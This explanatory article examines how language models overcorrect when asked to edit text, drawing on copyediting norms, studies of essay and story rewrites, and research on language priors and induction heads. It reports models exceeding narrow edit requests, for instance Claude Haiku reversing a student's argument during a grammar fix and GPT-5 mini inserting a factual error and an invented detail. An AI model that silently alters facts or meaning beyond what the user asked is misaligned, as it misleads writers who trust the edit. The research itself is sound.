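# How language models keep or change unusual details when they edit a user's text

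## Which details must an editor leave alone?

People who want a piece of writing corrected now often give it to a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The model usually removes the mistakes. It often also changes things that were never mistakes, so that an uncommon surname turns into a common one or a regional phrase into a standard one. Suppose a caterer pastes in this message and asks for corrections:

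> Dear Ms Jonson, the the tasting at Kwik Kroissant is on Tuesday 3 November at 4.10 pm. Kindly revert by Friday. We ain't never recieved a complaint from 217 guests.

The message has two plain errors, the doubled "the" and the spelling "recieved". It also has six details that a careful corrector would keep: the surname Jonson, the shop name, the date and time, "revert" in the sense of "reply", "ain't never", and the number 217. Each is a load-bearing detail, meaning that changing it would alter the text's facts, its meaning, or an effect or identity the writer intends. Edit fidelity is how well an edit makes the requested changes and leaves everything else as it was. An edit that fixes "recieved" but turns Jonson into Johnson has a fidelity problem, even if the result reads well. This fault is usually called overcorrection, which means changing text that was not wrong while correcting errors.

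### Four kinds of load-bearing detail

Facts and identifiers include dates, times, amounts and reference numbers. If 4.10 becomes 4.40, Ms Jonson arrives half an hour late. Changing it to "4:10 p.m." is harmless because only the format changes. An error in these details is hard to spot because the wrong version looks as plausible as the original. A reader can check the date against the weekday, since 3 November 2026 is a Tuesday and a slip to 4 November would contradict that. Nothing else in the message would reveal an error in 4.10 or 217. Rounding 217 to "over 200" would keep the sentence true, but it would no longer show that somebody counted.

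Names depend on exact spelling. Jonson and Johnson are both real surnames, and confusing them in a letter is at least a small insult. In a booking system, the wrong spelling may identify a different person. Even a name known to be wrong can be worth keeping. When a reader asked how to cite a book whose title page calls Ezra Fiske "Ezra Fisk", The Chicago Manual of Style's *Citation, Documentation of Sources* advised giving the correct name with a note of the printed spelling beside it, so that the form on the book is not lost.

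Changing dialect or register usually leaves the facts intact. "Revert" for "reply" is ordinary business English in India and Singapore, and "ain't never" belongs to African American English and to many regional and working-class varieties in the United States and Britain. Replacing "ain't never" to give "We have never received a complaint" keeps the claim, but the sentence no longer sounds like the person who wrote it. There is a decent argument for changing "revert", since a reader in Leeds might take it to mean "go back to an earlier state", but it depends on what Ms Jonson would understand, which the corrector doesn't know.

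Then there are deliberate oddities, things a writer got "wrong" on purpose: a pun, a child's speech in a novel, a brand name. Kwik Kroissant is an oddity and a name at once, so "Quick Croissant" would spoil the joke and also stop identifying the shop. Punctuation can be odd on purpose too. The comma splice, two full clauses joined by a comma alone, is a standard error that some novelists use for effect, as CIEP's *Glossary of editorial and publishing terms* acknowledges. (CIEP is the Chartered Institute of Editing and Proofreading, a British professional body.)

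A corrector can't identify errors from spelling alone. "The the" is a mistake in the caterer's message, but an English band is named The The. "Aminals" would be a typo in a biology essay, but Merriam-Webster's *How to use [Sic]* quotes a 1986 magazine article that mentions a compendium called *Funny Aminals*. Even "recieved" might have to stay if the caterer were quoting a guest's letter.

A writer working with nineteenth-century archives asked whether to keep the lower-case "empire" in "Roman empire" when quoting. The reply, on The Chicago Manual of Style's *Capitalization* page, was to distinguish "intended" from "unintended" spellings. Fixing an unintended typo or two is fine, but modernising every old-fashioned spelling changes the character of the document. That seems the right test, but it is hard to apply because the evidence for what a writer intended often lies outside the spelling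 itself, in the genre, the date, or the writer's habits elsewhere in the text.

### What human copyeditors do

*Professional Editorial Standards 2024* (2024), from the national association Editors Canada, requires copyeditors to make changes "without altering the intended meaning or introducing errors" and to keep the voice, tone and register consistent. Copyeditors correct punctuation, but they should know when to make exceptions, for instance in fiction or advertising copy. When they find a spelling mistake inside a quotation, they ask whether it was in the original.

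In *The Editor's Toughest Challenge* (2015), Carol Saller, who wrote *The Subversive Copy Editor*, argues that missing a writer's mistake is regrettable but introducing a new one is worse. She says an editor should be able to cite an authority for every mark on the page. An editor could cite any dictionary for "received" but would find no authority for "Johnson". The rule helps less with "ain't never", because plenty of grammar books would support the change, so the editor also needs a requirement to preserve voice. Saller gives a reason for that requirement in a later post for CMOS Shop Talk (2017), where she writes that people pick up many of their language preferences from local custom, sometimes extremely local, and wrongly believe them to be universal.

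How much an editor may change also depends on what the client has ordered. In a table that Jensen adapted from Amy Einsohn's *The Copyeditor's Handbook*, a light copyedit fixes ineffective phrases of up to several words if the repair does not impair the meaning. The editor points out weak sentences but does not revise them. According to Editors' Forum's *Editorial Services Guide*, a light edit does not smooth transitions, and only a medium edit makes structure parallel. The Cincinnati Review, a literary magazine, says in *Our Copyediting Philosophy* that it aims to change as little as possible, and its editors check that an author's habit is not a stylistic choice before they change it. Someone who types "please correct this" into a chat window has not specified how much the editor may change.

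CIEP's *What is copyediting?* describes an editor who corrects or queries apparent errors, including misspelled names and numbers that don't add up, and asks the author about anything the editor can't confirm alone. An editor should query the caterer's last sentence, because "a complaint from 217 guests" could mean that none of the 217 complained or that they never complained jointly, and only the caterer knows which. But queries take up the author's time, so Editors Canada wants editors to keep them to a minimum, and Saller tells editors to look things up first. For example, an editor could check the spelling of Kwik Kroissant on the shop's website in a minute.

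Editors also use two Latin words to protect unusual details. "Stet", "let it stand", cancels a change that somebody has already marked, so it only works when the change is visible on the page. "Sic", "thus", follows an odd word in a quotation to show that the original really has it. The Chicago Manual of Style's *Manuscript Preparation, Copyediting, and Proofreading* gives the example of a source that reads "Decreased costs are bad" where the writer surely meant the opposite. Correcting it without consulting the writer would be dangerous, because the correction reverses the meaning. For an innocuous typo, the same answer favours a silent fix, since "sic" can look like a sneer. Editors also keep a style sheet, a running list of the spellings a document uses, so a proofreader who finds "Jonson" on it knows to leave that spelling alone.

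These rules describe good practice, and Saller wrote her advice for beginners who were breaking them. The rules also don't determine a single correct edit of a given text. CIEP concedes that no two editors will make substantive changes in quite the same way. But the default is to leave the text alone unless there is a reason to change it.

### How a language model edits

Before a language model runs, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are common words and fragments of rarer ones. "Tuesday" is probably a single token and "Kroissant" several. From the tokens so far, the model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The system picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats.

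When the task is editing, "the tokens so far" means the user's instruction, the original text, and as much of the new version as the model has already written. Write x for the instruction and original together, and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the tokens of the new version. The probability of that version is then

P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁).

The model has to generate even the words it leaves unchanged, because no separate step copies them from the original. It writes "Tuesday" again because, with the original in its context, that token gets by far the highest probability at that point. The same calculation has to lead it to correct "recieved" but keep "Kwik", though neither is standard English spelling. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning may include a note to keep the shop's name. The note helps only by shifting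 the probabilities when the model comes to write the name.

Small risks of a copying error add up over a long text. Suppose, for illustration, that a model reproduces each token correctly 999 times in 1,000, and that errors are independent. A 50-token message would then contain no errors about 95 percent of the time, and a 1,000-token document about 37 percent. In practice, the risk varies within a text. It is very low for ordinary words like "is on" and higher where the model gives the original wording a low probability and a more common alternative exists, such as "Johnson" for "Jonson".

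*Predicted Outputs*, part of OpenAI's documentation for programmers, gives an example of this way of editing. A user wants to rename one property in a short piece of JavaScript from "username" to "email", and the model writes the whole piece out again. To save time, the user supplies the old code as a guess at the answer. The model can depart from the guess, but the system can work faster wherever the guess is right. The usage record lists 24 output tokens, including 14 from the guess.

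Whether a model rewrites the whole text or only part of it is partly a product decision. For canvas, an editing window in ChatGPT, OpenAI trained GPT-4o to make a targeted edit when the user had selected a passage and to favour a rewrite otherwise (*Introducing canvas*, 2024). Other tools have the model output only the replacements, which an ordinary program then applies to the original.

An editor with a pencil preserves a word by leaving it alone, and any change shows up as a mark. A model that regenerates the message has to reproduce every word that should stay the same, and it returns text with no marks. Unless the software displays the differences, the caterer has to compare the two versions to notice that the model changed "Ms Jonson" to "Ms Johnson" and restore the original spelling.

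### Minimal edits and fluency edits

"Correct this" can mean two things, which researchers in grammatical error correction (GEC) call minimal edits and fluency edits. GEC is the task of correcting errors in a text automatically, and researchers score the results against human corrections. A minimal edit fixes a clear error and otherwise keeps the writer's wording. A fluency edit changes the text more freely so that it reads more naturally, even where nothing was wrong.

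*JFLEG* (Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault, 2017) illustrates the difference between minimal and fluency corrections with an English learner's sentence: "they just creat impression such well that people are drag to buy it." The minimal correction, "They just create an impression so well that people are dragged to buy it," is grammatical but awkward. The fluency correction, "They just create such a good impression that people are compelled to buy it," is plainly better English, but it loses "dragged", which may have been exactly the image the writer had in mind. Fluency also leaves more room for disagreement. *JFLEG* includes four human corrections for each of 1,511 sentences, by annotators who were told to be conservative but still make the sentence sound natural. On average, the corrections differed more from one another than from the original.

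A minimal edit of the caterer's message only deletes one "the" and corrects the spelling of "received". A fluency edit might end "Please reply by Friday. None of our 217 guests has ever complained." This version is smoother, keeps the number and probably resolves the ambiguity correctly, but it also removes "revert" and "ain't never". It suits a caterer who wanted a polished business letter but overcorrects if the caterer only wanted the typos fixed.

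Models told only to correct grammatical errors tend to make the text more fluent as well, swapping in synonyms and rephrasing clauses that were already sound, as *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (Karpo and Chernodub, 2026) describes. One prompt tested in the paper to prevent this tells the model to make "MINIMAL, PRECISE edits" and not to rewrite or paraphrase. Such a preservation instruction tells the model to keep the original except where a change is needed, but the model still decides what counts as an error. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz, 2025) attributes this tendency to over-edit to training that rewards predicting the next token and to the flexibility models gain from later training to follow instructions, but does not test this explanation separately. It also notes that the standard minimal-edit benchmarks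 penalise a wrong change more heavily than a missed error, in line with Saller's ranking.

An edit can go badly wrong even when the instruction is narrow. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked models to revise student essays about self-driving cars. In one condition, the models were asked to fix surface errors without changing the content. One student had argued that America was perhaps not ready, since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Anthropic's Claude Haiku changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but still concluded that America is not ready. The edit reversed the comparison and dropped the "perhaps", so the conclusion is now firmer but no longer follows from the reason. The model also had an expert's feedback on the draft, which might explain some new material at the end of the passage but seems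 unlikely to explain the reversal.

The size of a change is a poor guide to the harm it does. Napoles and colleagues classify corrections partly by length. A minimal edit changes one or two tokens, while a fluency edit covers reordering, rewriting and anything longer. By that measure, rewriting the caterer's last sentence is a large edit and changing Jonson to Johnson is a tiny one. But the rewrite may be justified if the caterer wanted polish, while the misspelled name is wrong whether the task is minimal correction or polishing.

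## How much do models change when asked to change little?

Comparing a model's edits with the writer's own revisions helps show whether the model has changed too much, and a collection of student essays makes this possible. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students each drafted an opinion piece for or against self-driving cars. An expert commented on every draft, covering surface matters such as word choice and content such as claims and evidence, and the students then revised their own work. Abdulhai and colleagues, who found the grammar edit that reversed a student's argument, gave the same first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku.

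The study used five instructions. Three were for a general revision, a "minimal" edit and a grammar correction. The other two were to finish the essay from its first paragraph and to expand it, both of which required new content. In the main runs, the model also received the expert's comments.

The students typically changed how often they used any part of speech by less than 5 percent between drafts. When asked for "minimal" edits, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56 percent and increased adjectives by 40 to 87 percent. Abdulhai and colleagues interpret the loss of pronouns as a sign that impersonal prose is replacing argument from personal experience.

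They also looked for shifts in meaning with an embedding model, which converts each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. When each list is reduced to two numbers, every essay can be plotted as a point on a map and every revision as an arrow between two points. The arrows for the students' revisions were short and pointed in all directions, while those for the models' revisions were long, nearly parallel, and ended in a part of the map with no human essays.

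Abdulhai and colleagues interpret the common direction as a drift in opinion towards support for self-driving cars. That may be right for some essays. But an embedding reflects tone and genre as well as claims, so the arrows could also point towards more polished op-eds, whatever their conclusions. Because all 86 essays are on the same topic, the map can't separate these two explanations.

### The wording of the "minimal" prompt

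The body of the paper describes the minimal instruction as a request for necessary corrections only, but the prompt in the appendix is "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." A human copyeditor given that prompt would also change most of the sentences. If the appendix is accurate, the figures for pronouns and adjectives describe rewriting at constant length and are weak evidence about minimal edits. A later paper on personal narratives has already cited the study as evidence of drift under "minimal edits".

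The study's own measurements fit the appendix. Abdulhai and colleagues measured how much the vocabulary changed with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let P(w) and Q(w) be the shares of word w in the old and new versions, and let M(w) be the average of the two. Then

JSD = ½ Σ P(w) log [P(w)/M(w)] + ½ Σ Q(w) log [Q(w)/M(w)],

where the sums run over all words. The result is 0 when both versions use the same words equally often, and it grows as they share fewer. With the expert's comments attached, the three models averaged between 0.32 and 0.48 for grammar edits and between 0.57 and 0.62 for "minimal" ones. Claude Haiku even replaced more words under the "minimal" prompt than in a general revision (0.57 against 0.48). A real request for minimal changes would hardly have that effect.

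The grammar prompt, "Revise this essay for grammar", is a fairer test, but the results depend a good deal on whether the model also receives the expert's comments, because a page of advice about weak evidence conflicts with an instruction to fix grammar. Without the comments, the vocabulary change in grammar edits drops by roughly a third or more, to between 0.19 and 0.28. The students' own revisions mostly fall between 0.2 and 0.3. The shift on the embedding map also becomes small, at 0.039 for Gemini and 0.051 for GPT-5 mini, compared with 0.347 and 0.240 under the "minimal" prompt without comments. Much of the large change in this study therefore seems to come from the word "rewrite" and the expert's advice.

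Matching the students is still a poor result for a grammar edit, because the students were reworking their arguments. One student's essay opened with a crash that injured a roommate's friends on their way to a birthday party. When revising, the student added a paragraph about lost jobs but left the opening sentence unchanged, including the missing hyphen in "twenty first". GPT-5 mini's grammar edit added the hyphen, as a copyeditor would, but it also turned a claim into a condition. The student had written that self-driving cars would help the environment "as they would be electric", and the edit changed this to "if self-driving cars are electric". The general revision changed the "slippery" road to "icy", a detail the student never supplied.

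Another student listed the places that were testing such cars: Washington, D.C., Nevada, Florida, Michigan and California. GPT-5 mini's grammar edit called them "several states", which introduced a factual error because Washington, D.C. is not a state. The edit also replaced "is cool" with "sounds appealing". The student had written, without qualification, that the cars will hinder society more than they help it, and the edit limited this claim to "the near term". It also added an explanation of what hackers might do to a car. That addition is easier to excuse, because the student's own revision has a similar explanation, so the expert had probably asked for one. The edit kept both quotations from an insurance website word for word.

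These examples show that a grammar edit can damage an essential detail, but not how often it happens. Abdulhai and colleagues write that the models frequently changed students' conclusions, and they give examples but no count for the edited essays. A reversal like Claude Haiku's could happen in one essay in five or one in 80. The three models were also small and cheap, and better models have since overtaken all three. A stronger model might be much better at following a clear instruction to leave things alone, but this would need to be tested.

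### Does the meaning survive?

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues find that models make people's writing more alike but keep its core content.

About 778,000 of the study's more than 880,000 texts are Reddit stories, local news articles and research abstracts that the team used to track writing over time. The variance in writing complexity declined in all three groups after ChatGPT's release. But it was already declining in the abstracts, and the team could not show that AI use predicted the change in the news articles. These trends are suggestive, but nobody knows which texts a model edited or what its user asked for.

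In the much smaller experiment on editing, Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit posts and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT under a range of prompts. They report significant reductions of 21 to 50 percent in the variance of complexity across datasets and models. A prompt about syntax and grammar lowered the variance by roughly 18 to 25 percent in five of six combinations of model and text type, but raised it in the sixth, Llama on abstracts.

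A fall in variance means that the texts in a group have become more alike in complexity. It doesn't tell us whether a particular text kept its surname or its date. For content, Sourati and colleagues relied on cosine similarity between embeddings. If a and b are the lists of numbers for the original and the rewrite, the similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. Some 87 percent of the scores were above 0.95.

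*Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026), which tests newer and larger models, also concludes that rewriting changes form far more than content. Rewrites of personal stories averaged 0.84 to 0.90 in similarity to the originals, depending on the model, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of stories. Sourati and colleagues don't report a score for random pairs, so it is harder to tell how much content is preserved at a score of 0.95.

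Van Nuenen used a MiniLM embedding model, as did Abdulhai and colleagues for some of their maps, but they reached opposite conclusions because they made different comparisons. Van Nuenen compared rewrites with unrelated stories to see whether each rewrite was still recognisably the same story. Abdulhai and colleagues asked whether a model had moved an essay further than its author did. A rewritten essay that keeps its topic and most of its points can stay far closer to the original than an unrelated essay would be, even when the model has changed it much more than the student did.

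The kind of text probably matters as well. A story about a break-up is still about the break-up after heavy polishing, but adding or removing one "not" can reverse an argument. Neither measure works well for checking a single claim or detail. The weakness is clearest in the vocabulary measure, since "the benefits outweigh the drawbacks" and "the drawbacks outweigh the benefits" contain the same words and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them is therefore exactly 0.

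The three studies therefore disagree less about meaning than they seem to, since all of their results are compatible with the gist of a text usually surviving an edit. The only evidence here on whether individual claims survive is the handful of altered passages in the student essays.

### What happens to the writer's voice

The evidence on voice is more consistent. Van Nuenen took 300 first-person stories, averaging 244 words, from Reddit, transcribed oral histories and similar sources. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every story under three prompts. The first asked the model to improve the story while preserving its meaning, the second just to rewrite it, and the third to improve it "while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone".

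He tracked 13 features of style that researchers use to tell writers apart, such as word length and the share of function words (small grammatical words like "of" and "the"). When asked simply to improve the stories, all three models moved each feature in the same direction. Contractions fell by 31 percent and first-person pronouns by 9 percent. Commas rose by 67 percent, and the share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26 to 72 percent. Pronouns fell much less than in the student essays, perhaps because an essayist can cut "I believe" without losing the argument, while a story about oneself needs "I".

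One of the stories begins "We'd been friends since year 9". GPT-5.4 changed this to "We had been friends since Year 9", and "I'm absolutely broken" to "I am absolutely broken". The facts are the same, but the narrator no longer sounds much like a teenager who has just left school and can't stop crying. GPT-5.4 also corrected "everyday" to "every day", which a minimal edit would have done too.

Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes somewhat. Van Nuenen expressed each change as Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the standard deviation, so that he could compare features with different units. By convention, 0.8 counts as a large effect. The average over all features and models was 1.11 with the plain request to improve and 0.76 with the request to preserve the voice, a reduction of 32 percent. Changes in word length and emotional vocabulary shrank by about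 55 percent, but the loss of first-person pronouns and function words shrank by only 10 to 15 percent. GPT-5.4 and Claude overcorrected on contractions, using slightly more than the writers had.

Van Nuenen suggests that an instruction to preserve a text is better at stopping a model from adding things than from removing them. If he is right, the instruction is weaker against the main risk to details the text depends on, which is that the model will remove them. But his prompt also asked the model to improve the text, so its preservation instruction was mild. A user who typed "fix the typos and touch nothing else" might keep more of those details.

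The choice of model made at least as much difference as the prompt:

| Model | Average change, "improve" | Average change, "preserve the voice" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 0.97 |

Even when the prompt did not mention voice, GPT-5.4 changed the stories less than the other two models did when asked to preserve it. But GPT-5 mini made the largest changes of the three models to the student essays, so a model's maker is evidently not a reliable predictor of how heavily the model edits.

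Van Nuenen also tried to match each rewrite to its source by style alone. His method found the right source for 14.3 percent of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7 percent of Claude's and 1.0 percent of Gemini's, compared with 0.3 percent expected from guessing. *Voice Under Revision* does not report how often the method matches two unedited stories by the same writer, so it is unclear how much recognizable style the originals had to begin with.

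*The Assistant Erased You* (2026) measures how well programs can identify an author from samples of earlier writing, before and after an AI edits the text. Before any rewriting, a program based on surface habits scored 0.81 on blog posts, 0.94 on emails from the energy company Enron and 0.91 on Reuters news stories. Heavy rewriting by an AI lowered these scores by 38.5, 28.7 and 10 points. The Reuters score may have fallen least because the journalists' text was already close to the polished register that models produce. Correcting only the grammar had a much smaller effect in all three collections, so a narrow request seems to protect the writer's habits considerably.

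Style also gives hints about who a writer is. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to predict traits such as age group, gender and personality from people's own texts, then ran them on rewritten versions. The F1 score, which combines how many cases a classifier catches with how often it is right, fell by about six points on average. For gender, it fell from 0.694 to 0.623. Random guessing would score 0.495, so the classifier lost about a third of its advantage over chance. For age group, it lost nearly all of that advantage. The classifiers also guessed "older", "male" and "Democrat" too often on the rewritten texts. Part of the loss may have occurred because the classifiers were trained only on unedited writing. Sourati and colleagues also acknowledge that some people would be glad to reveal less about themselves.

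Findings about text that a model writes from scratch don't automatically apply to editing. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compared the two. Across eight models and five domains, generated text consistently had higher entropy (roughly, it was less predictable) and a more varied vocabulary than human writing. Editing increased vocabulary variety only slightly and lowered entropy. The clearest sign of editing was a change in lexical density, the proportion of words that carry content. This agrees with van Nuenen's finding that function words are among the features rewriting affects most.

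### Can writers put their voice back?

A writer who dislikes the result can edit it again. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well that works with 81 people, using tasks where personal style matters, such as wedding vows and apology letters. Participants noted a few details for each task. They wrote some of the texts alone. For the others, OpenAI's o4-mini turned their notes into a draft of about 150 words, which they edited for at least two minutes to make it sound like themselves.

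Baumler and colleagues used an embedding model trained to recognise authors to compare the texts. Editing brought the drafts closer to each person's own style, and closer to that person's style than to other participants'. So people were adding something individual, not just removing whatever sounded like a machine. But the edited drafts remained much closer to the language model's writing than to the participants' unassisted writing. They also resembled other people's edited drafts more than what their own editor wrote unassisted.

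The participants mostly didn't notice this gap, and on average they rated their edited drafts as just as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone. Their ratings correlated only weakly with the measured similarity (0.24). When asked how they would like to write such texts in future, 58 of the 81 chose to edit a model's draft, 20 preferred to write alone and three would use the draft unedited.

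The edits were often small and specific. People changed "cozy" to "comfortable" and "assistance" to "help", switched to British spelling, or added religious language to a eulogy. One replaced "Zoom" with "WhatsApp video call". Some nonstandard edits, including what may have been typos, brought the text closer to the individual participant's own writing. An automatic corrector would probably undo some of these.

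The ratings and the measurements may differ because participants looked for well-known signs of AI writing, such as long dashes or the word "delve", and missed subtler ones. Or the embedding model may respond to features that people don't regard as part of their voice. Baumler and colleagues leave both possibilities open. The study also has limitations. The letters were never going to be sent, and, as the researchers point out, the samples of unassisted writing came from different tasks. A eulogy might therefore be measured against an apology, which could make people's success look smaller than it was.

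Abdulhai and colleagues found a similar result when they asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. Of the 55 who could use a model, 27 relied on it heavily. This group rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice than people without access did, yet they were about equally satisfied. The proportion of their essays that took no side was also 69 percent higher. But people chose how much to use the model, and those with no strong opinion about money may have relied on it most.

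Participants in both experiments started from a model's text or an empty page. Someone who asks for corrections can compare the result with their own draft, so lost wording should be easier to notice.

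## Why does edited text become more typical?

When models edited the student essays and personal stories, most of their changes made the wording more typical. Text is typical if a language model gives it a high probability and atypical if the probability is low. For example, "Johnson" is more typical than "Jonson", and "please reply" is more typical than "kindly revert". A model's language prior is its estimate of what text is likely before it takes the given text into account.

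One explanation for this drift is that models learn mostly by predicting the next token. Another involves the parts of a model that copy text, and a third involves later training on human preferences. All three could affect a single edit.

### Training to predict the next token

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argue that next-token training affects a model even on tasks where the likelihood of the answer ought to be irrelevant. Their argument uses Bayes' rule. Write x for the input and y for a possible output. The model should pick the y with the highest P(y | x), and

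P(y | x) ∝ P(x | y) × P(y).

P(y) is the language prior, and P(x | y) measures how well y fits the input. If a task has exactly one right answer, P(x | y) is zero for every other answer, so the prior has no effect. But a trained model only approximates P(x | y), so some wrong answers keep a little probability, and the prior favors the more typical ones. McCoy and colleagues expect a model's errors to look as if it computed these two factors, though they don't claim that it does.

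In the caterer's letter to Ms Jonson, suppose the prior makes "Johnson" 50 times as likely as "Jonson", and seeing "Jonson" on the page is 200 to 1 evidence for "Jonson" (both numbers are invented). The combined odds are then 4 to 1 in favour of keeping the name, and a model that samples from these odds would change it one time in five. If the evidence were only 40 to 1, "Johnson" would be more probable.

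To test the argument, McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode sentences in which every letter had moved 13 places along the alphabet. It got 51 percent right when the answer was a likely sentence and 13 percent when it was an unlikely one. The likely sentences came from a news site. The team made the unlikely ones by swapping in odd words and then shuffling the order, which produced sentences like "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 was also better at reversing a list of words when the answer was likely, getting 97 percent right compared with 53 percent for unlikely answers. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97 percent of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17 percent when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text.

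Another cipher test is closer to editing. McCoy and colleagues took ordinary sentences and changed one word in each to a similar-looking word that made little sense there. GPT-4 decoded "a bridge of their owl" as "a bridge of their own", and a plan to collaborate with "otters" became one to collaborate with "others". Both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 returned the ordinary sentence more often than the altered one, which was the correct answer. In another sentence, GPT-4 changed the name "Annathon" to "Annabeth". McCoy and colleagues point out that this tendency is useful when the odd word is a typo. They also mention earlier work in which models asked to repeat a sentence containing a typo often fixed it.

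These results are dated, because they come from 2023 models that mostly answered without first writing out any reasoning. Decoding a cipher also involves much more uncertainty about the input than correcting a letter written in plain text, so the prior can affect the output more. The paper analyses only next-token training, although GPT-4 had also gone through later training.

Reasoning reduced the effect but did not remove it in o1-preview, the first model that OpenAI trained to reason. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that the model's accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47 percent for the least likely sentences to 92 percent for the most likely. The model also used more reasoning tokens for unlikely answers. The model generates its reasoning as text, so the prior may affect that too.

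Later tests used puzzles. The 11 models in *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) were nearly perfect on well-known puzzles but did much worse when the researchers altered the conditions to make the solution trivial. Prompting the models to think step by step helped, but they still did worse on the altered puzzles. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, found that reasoning models often override the user's clearly stated conditions and solve the familiar version of the problem.

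Whether this is a fault is debatable. If nearly every riddle in the training data needs a clever answer, it is statistically sound to expect the same of the next one. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) considers this objection and replies that the models still fail to check whether the riddle they are given needs a clever answer. The same applies to editing. Most people who write "recieved" have made a mistake, so expecting a spelling error is often right, but a corrector still has to check the particular word.

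Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Copying Under Repetition* that today's leading models copy random strings almost flawlessly. Random strings are highly atypical, so low probability alone can't explain why a strong model miscopies text. Bayes' rule suggests that the prior causes errors only when some more typical text also fits the input fairly well. "Jonson" is one letter away from the more common "Johnson", while a random string usually has no such close alternative.

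Evidence from smaller models fits this. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had open models of up to eight billion parameters copy passages from contracts, scientific articles and code. At each step, they compared the model's score for the correct token with its score for the strongest alternative. In Qwen3-8B, the correct token usually scored much higher. When the model made an error in the middle of a passage, the correct token had typically scored just below a plausible alternative. A modest prior favoring the alternative could therefore be enough to cause such an error.

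### Two routes for copying

Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current position. Some of these, called induction heads, specialise in copying. For example, a tokenizer might split "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". If the word appears earlier in the text and the model has just written "w" again, an induction head finds the token that followed the earlier "w" and raises the probability of "ax". Repeating this step reproduces the whole word without requiring any information about what it means.

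In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that models also have a second type of induction head, which they call the concept induction head. These heads attend to the end of a multi-token word, where a model tends to store the word's meaning, and carry the whole word over at once. The heads that carry over one token at a time are called token induction heads.

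Feucht and colleagues located both types by patching, which means taking the output of one component in one run of a model and putting it into another run. For concept heads, the procedure goes like this:

1. Give the model a row of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then a line break, the same row again, and "w". The model can now predict "ax" by copying.
2. Make a second prompt in which other random tokens replace everything before the line break, so that there is nothing left to copy.
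3. Run the model on the second prompt, but overwrite one head's output at the token just before the final "w" with its output from the first run.
4. Measure how much this raises the probability of "ax".

The position in step 3 is the important part. At that point the next token is "w", so a head that copies one token at a time would be promoting "w". If the transplanted output also makes "ax" more likely one step later, the head was probably carrying the whole word. Its score is the average rise over 1,024 words and names:

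score = average of [P(second token | patched run) − P(second token | unpatched run)].

To score token heads, the researchers replaced the word with random tokens and measured the probability of the very next token. The highest-scoring heads on the two measures overlapped little.

The top heads of each type were then disabled by fixing their outputs at average values. Without its concept heads, Llama-2-7B became worse at translating words and finding synonyms, but could still copy word for word. Without its token heads, it could translate and could copy English words, but it failed to copy nonsense. A nonsense string has no meaning for concept heads to carry, so only token heads can reproduce it, while either type can reproduce an ordinary English word.

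Feucht and colleagues compare the damaged model to people with deep dyslexia, who can understand a written word without access to its spelling. One patient read "canary" as "parrot".

The result closest to editing came from disabling only 32 token heads and then prompting the model to copy a sentence from Nabokov's *Pale Fire*. The copy dropped the phrase "not without pleasure" from the narrator's account of rereading his comments, changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines", and turned "my poet's fiery orb" into "his fiery orb". It keeps most of the sense and reads like a fluency edit, though the task was to copy. Llama-3-8B, damaged in the same way, rewrote a short Python loop more compactly.

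The same mechanism might explain what happens to rare names, though this is an inference. "Jonson" is between a nonsense string and an ordinary word. A concept head might carry something like "English surname that sounds like John's son", which fits "Johnson" just as well, and then only the token heads would preserve the missing "h". "Kwik Kroissant" also means the same as "Quick Croissant" and differs only in spelling. The experiments used four open models with roughly seven or eight billion parameters, none of which had been trained as an assistant, and the results for one of them, Pythia, were less clear. The researchers had to damage the models to get paraphrases, and they did not test whether a request to polish a text shifts an intact model from the token route to the concept route.

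Today's leading models still seem to copy by matching. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro strings of two symbols to copy, with many repeated stretches. All three models failed on a substantial share of the strings, and they did worse the more exact repetition a string contained. Induction heads would be expected to cause this problem, because a repeated stretch offers several earlier places to continue from. Guo and colleagues found a similar problem with long runs of the same letter, which models made too long or too short.

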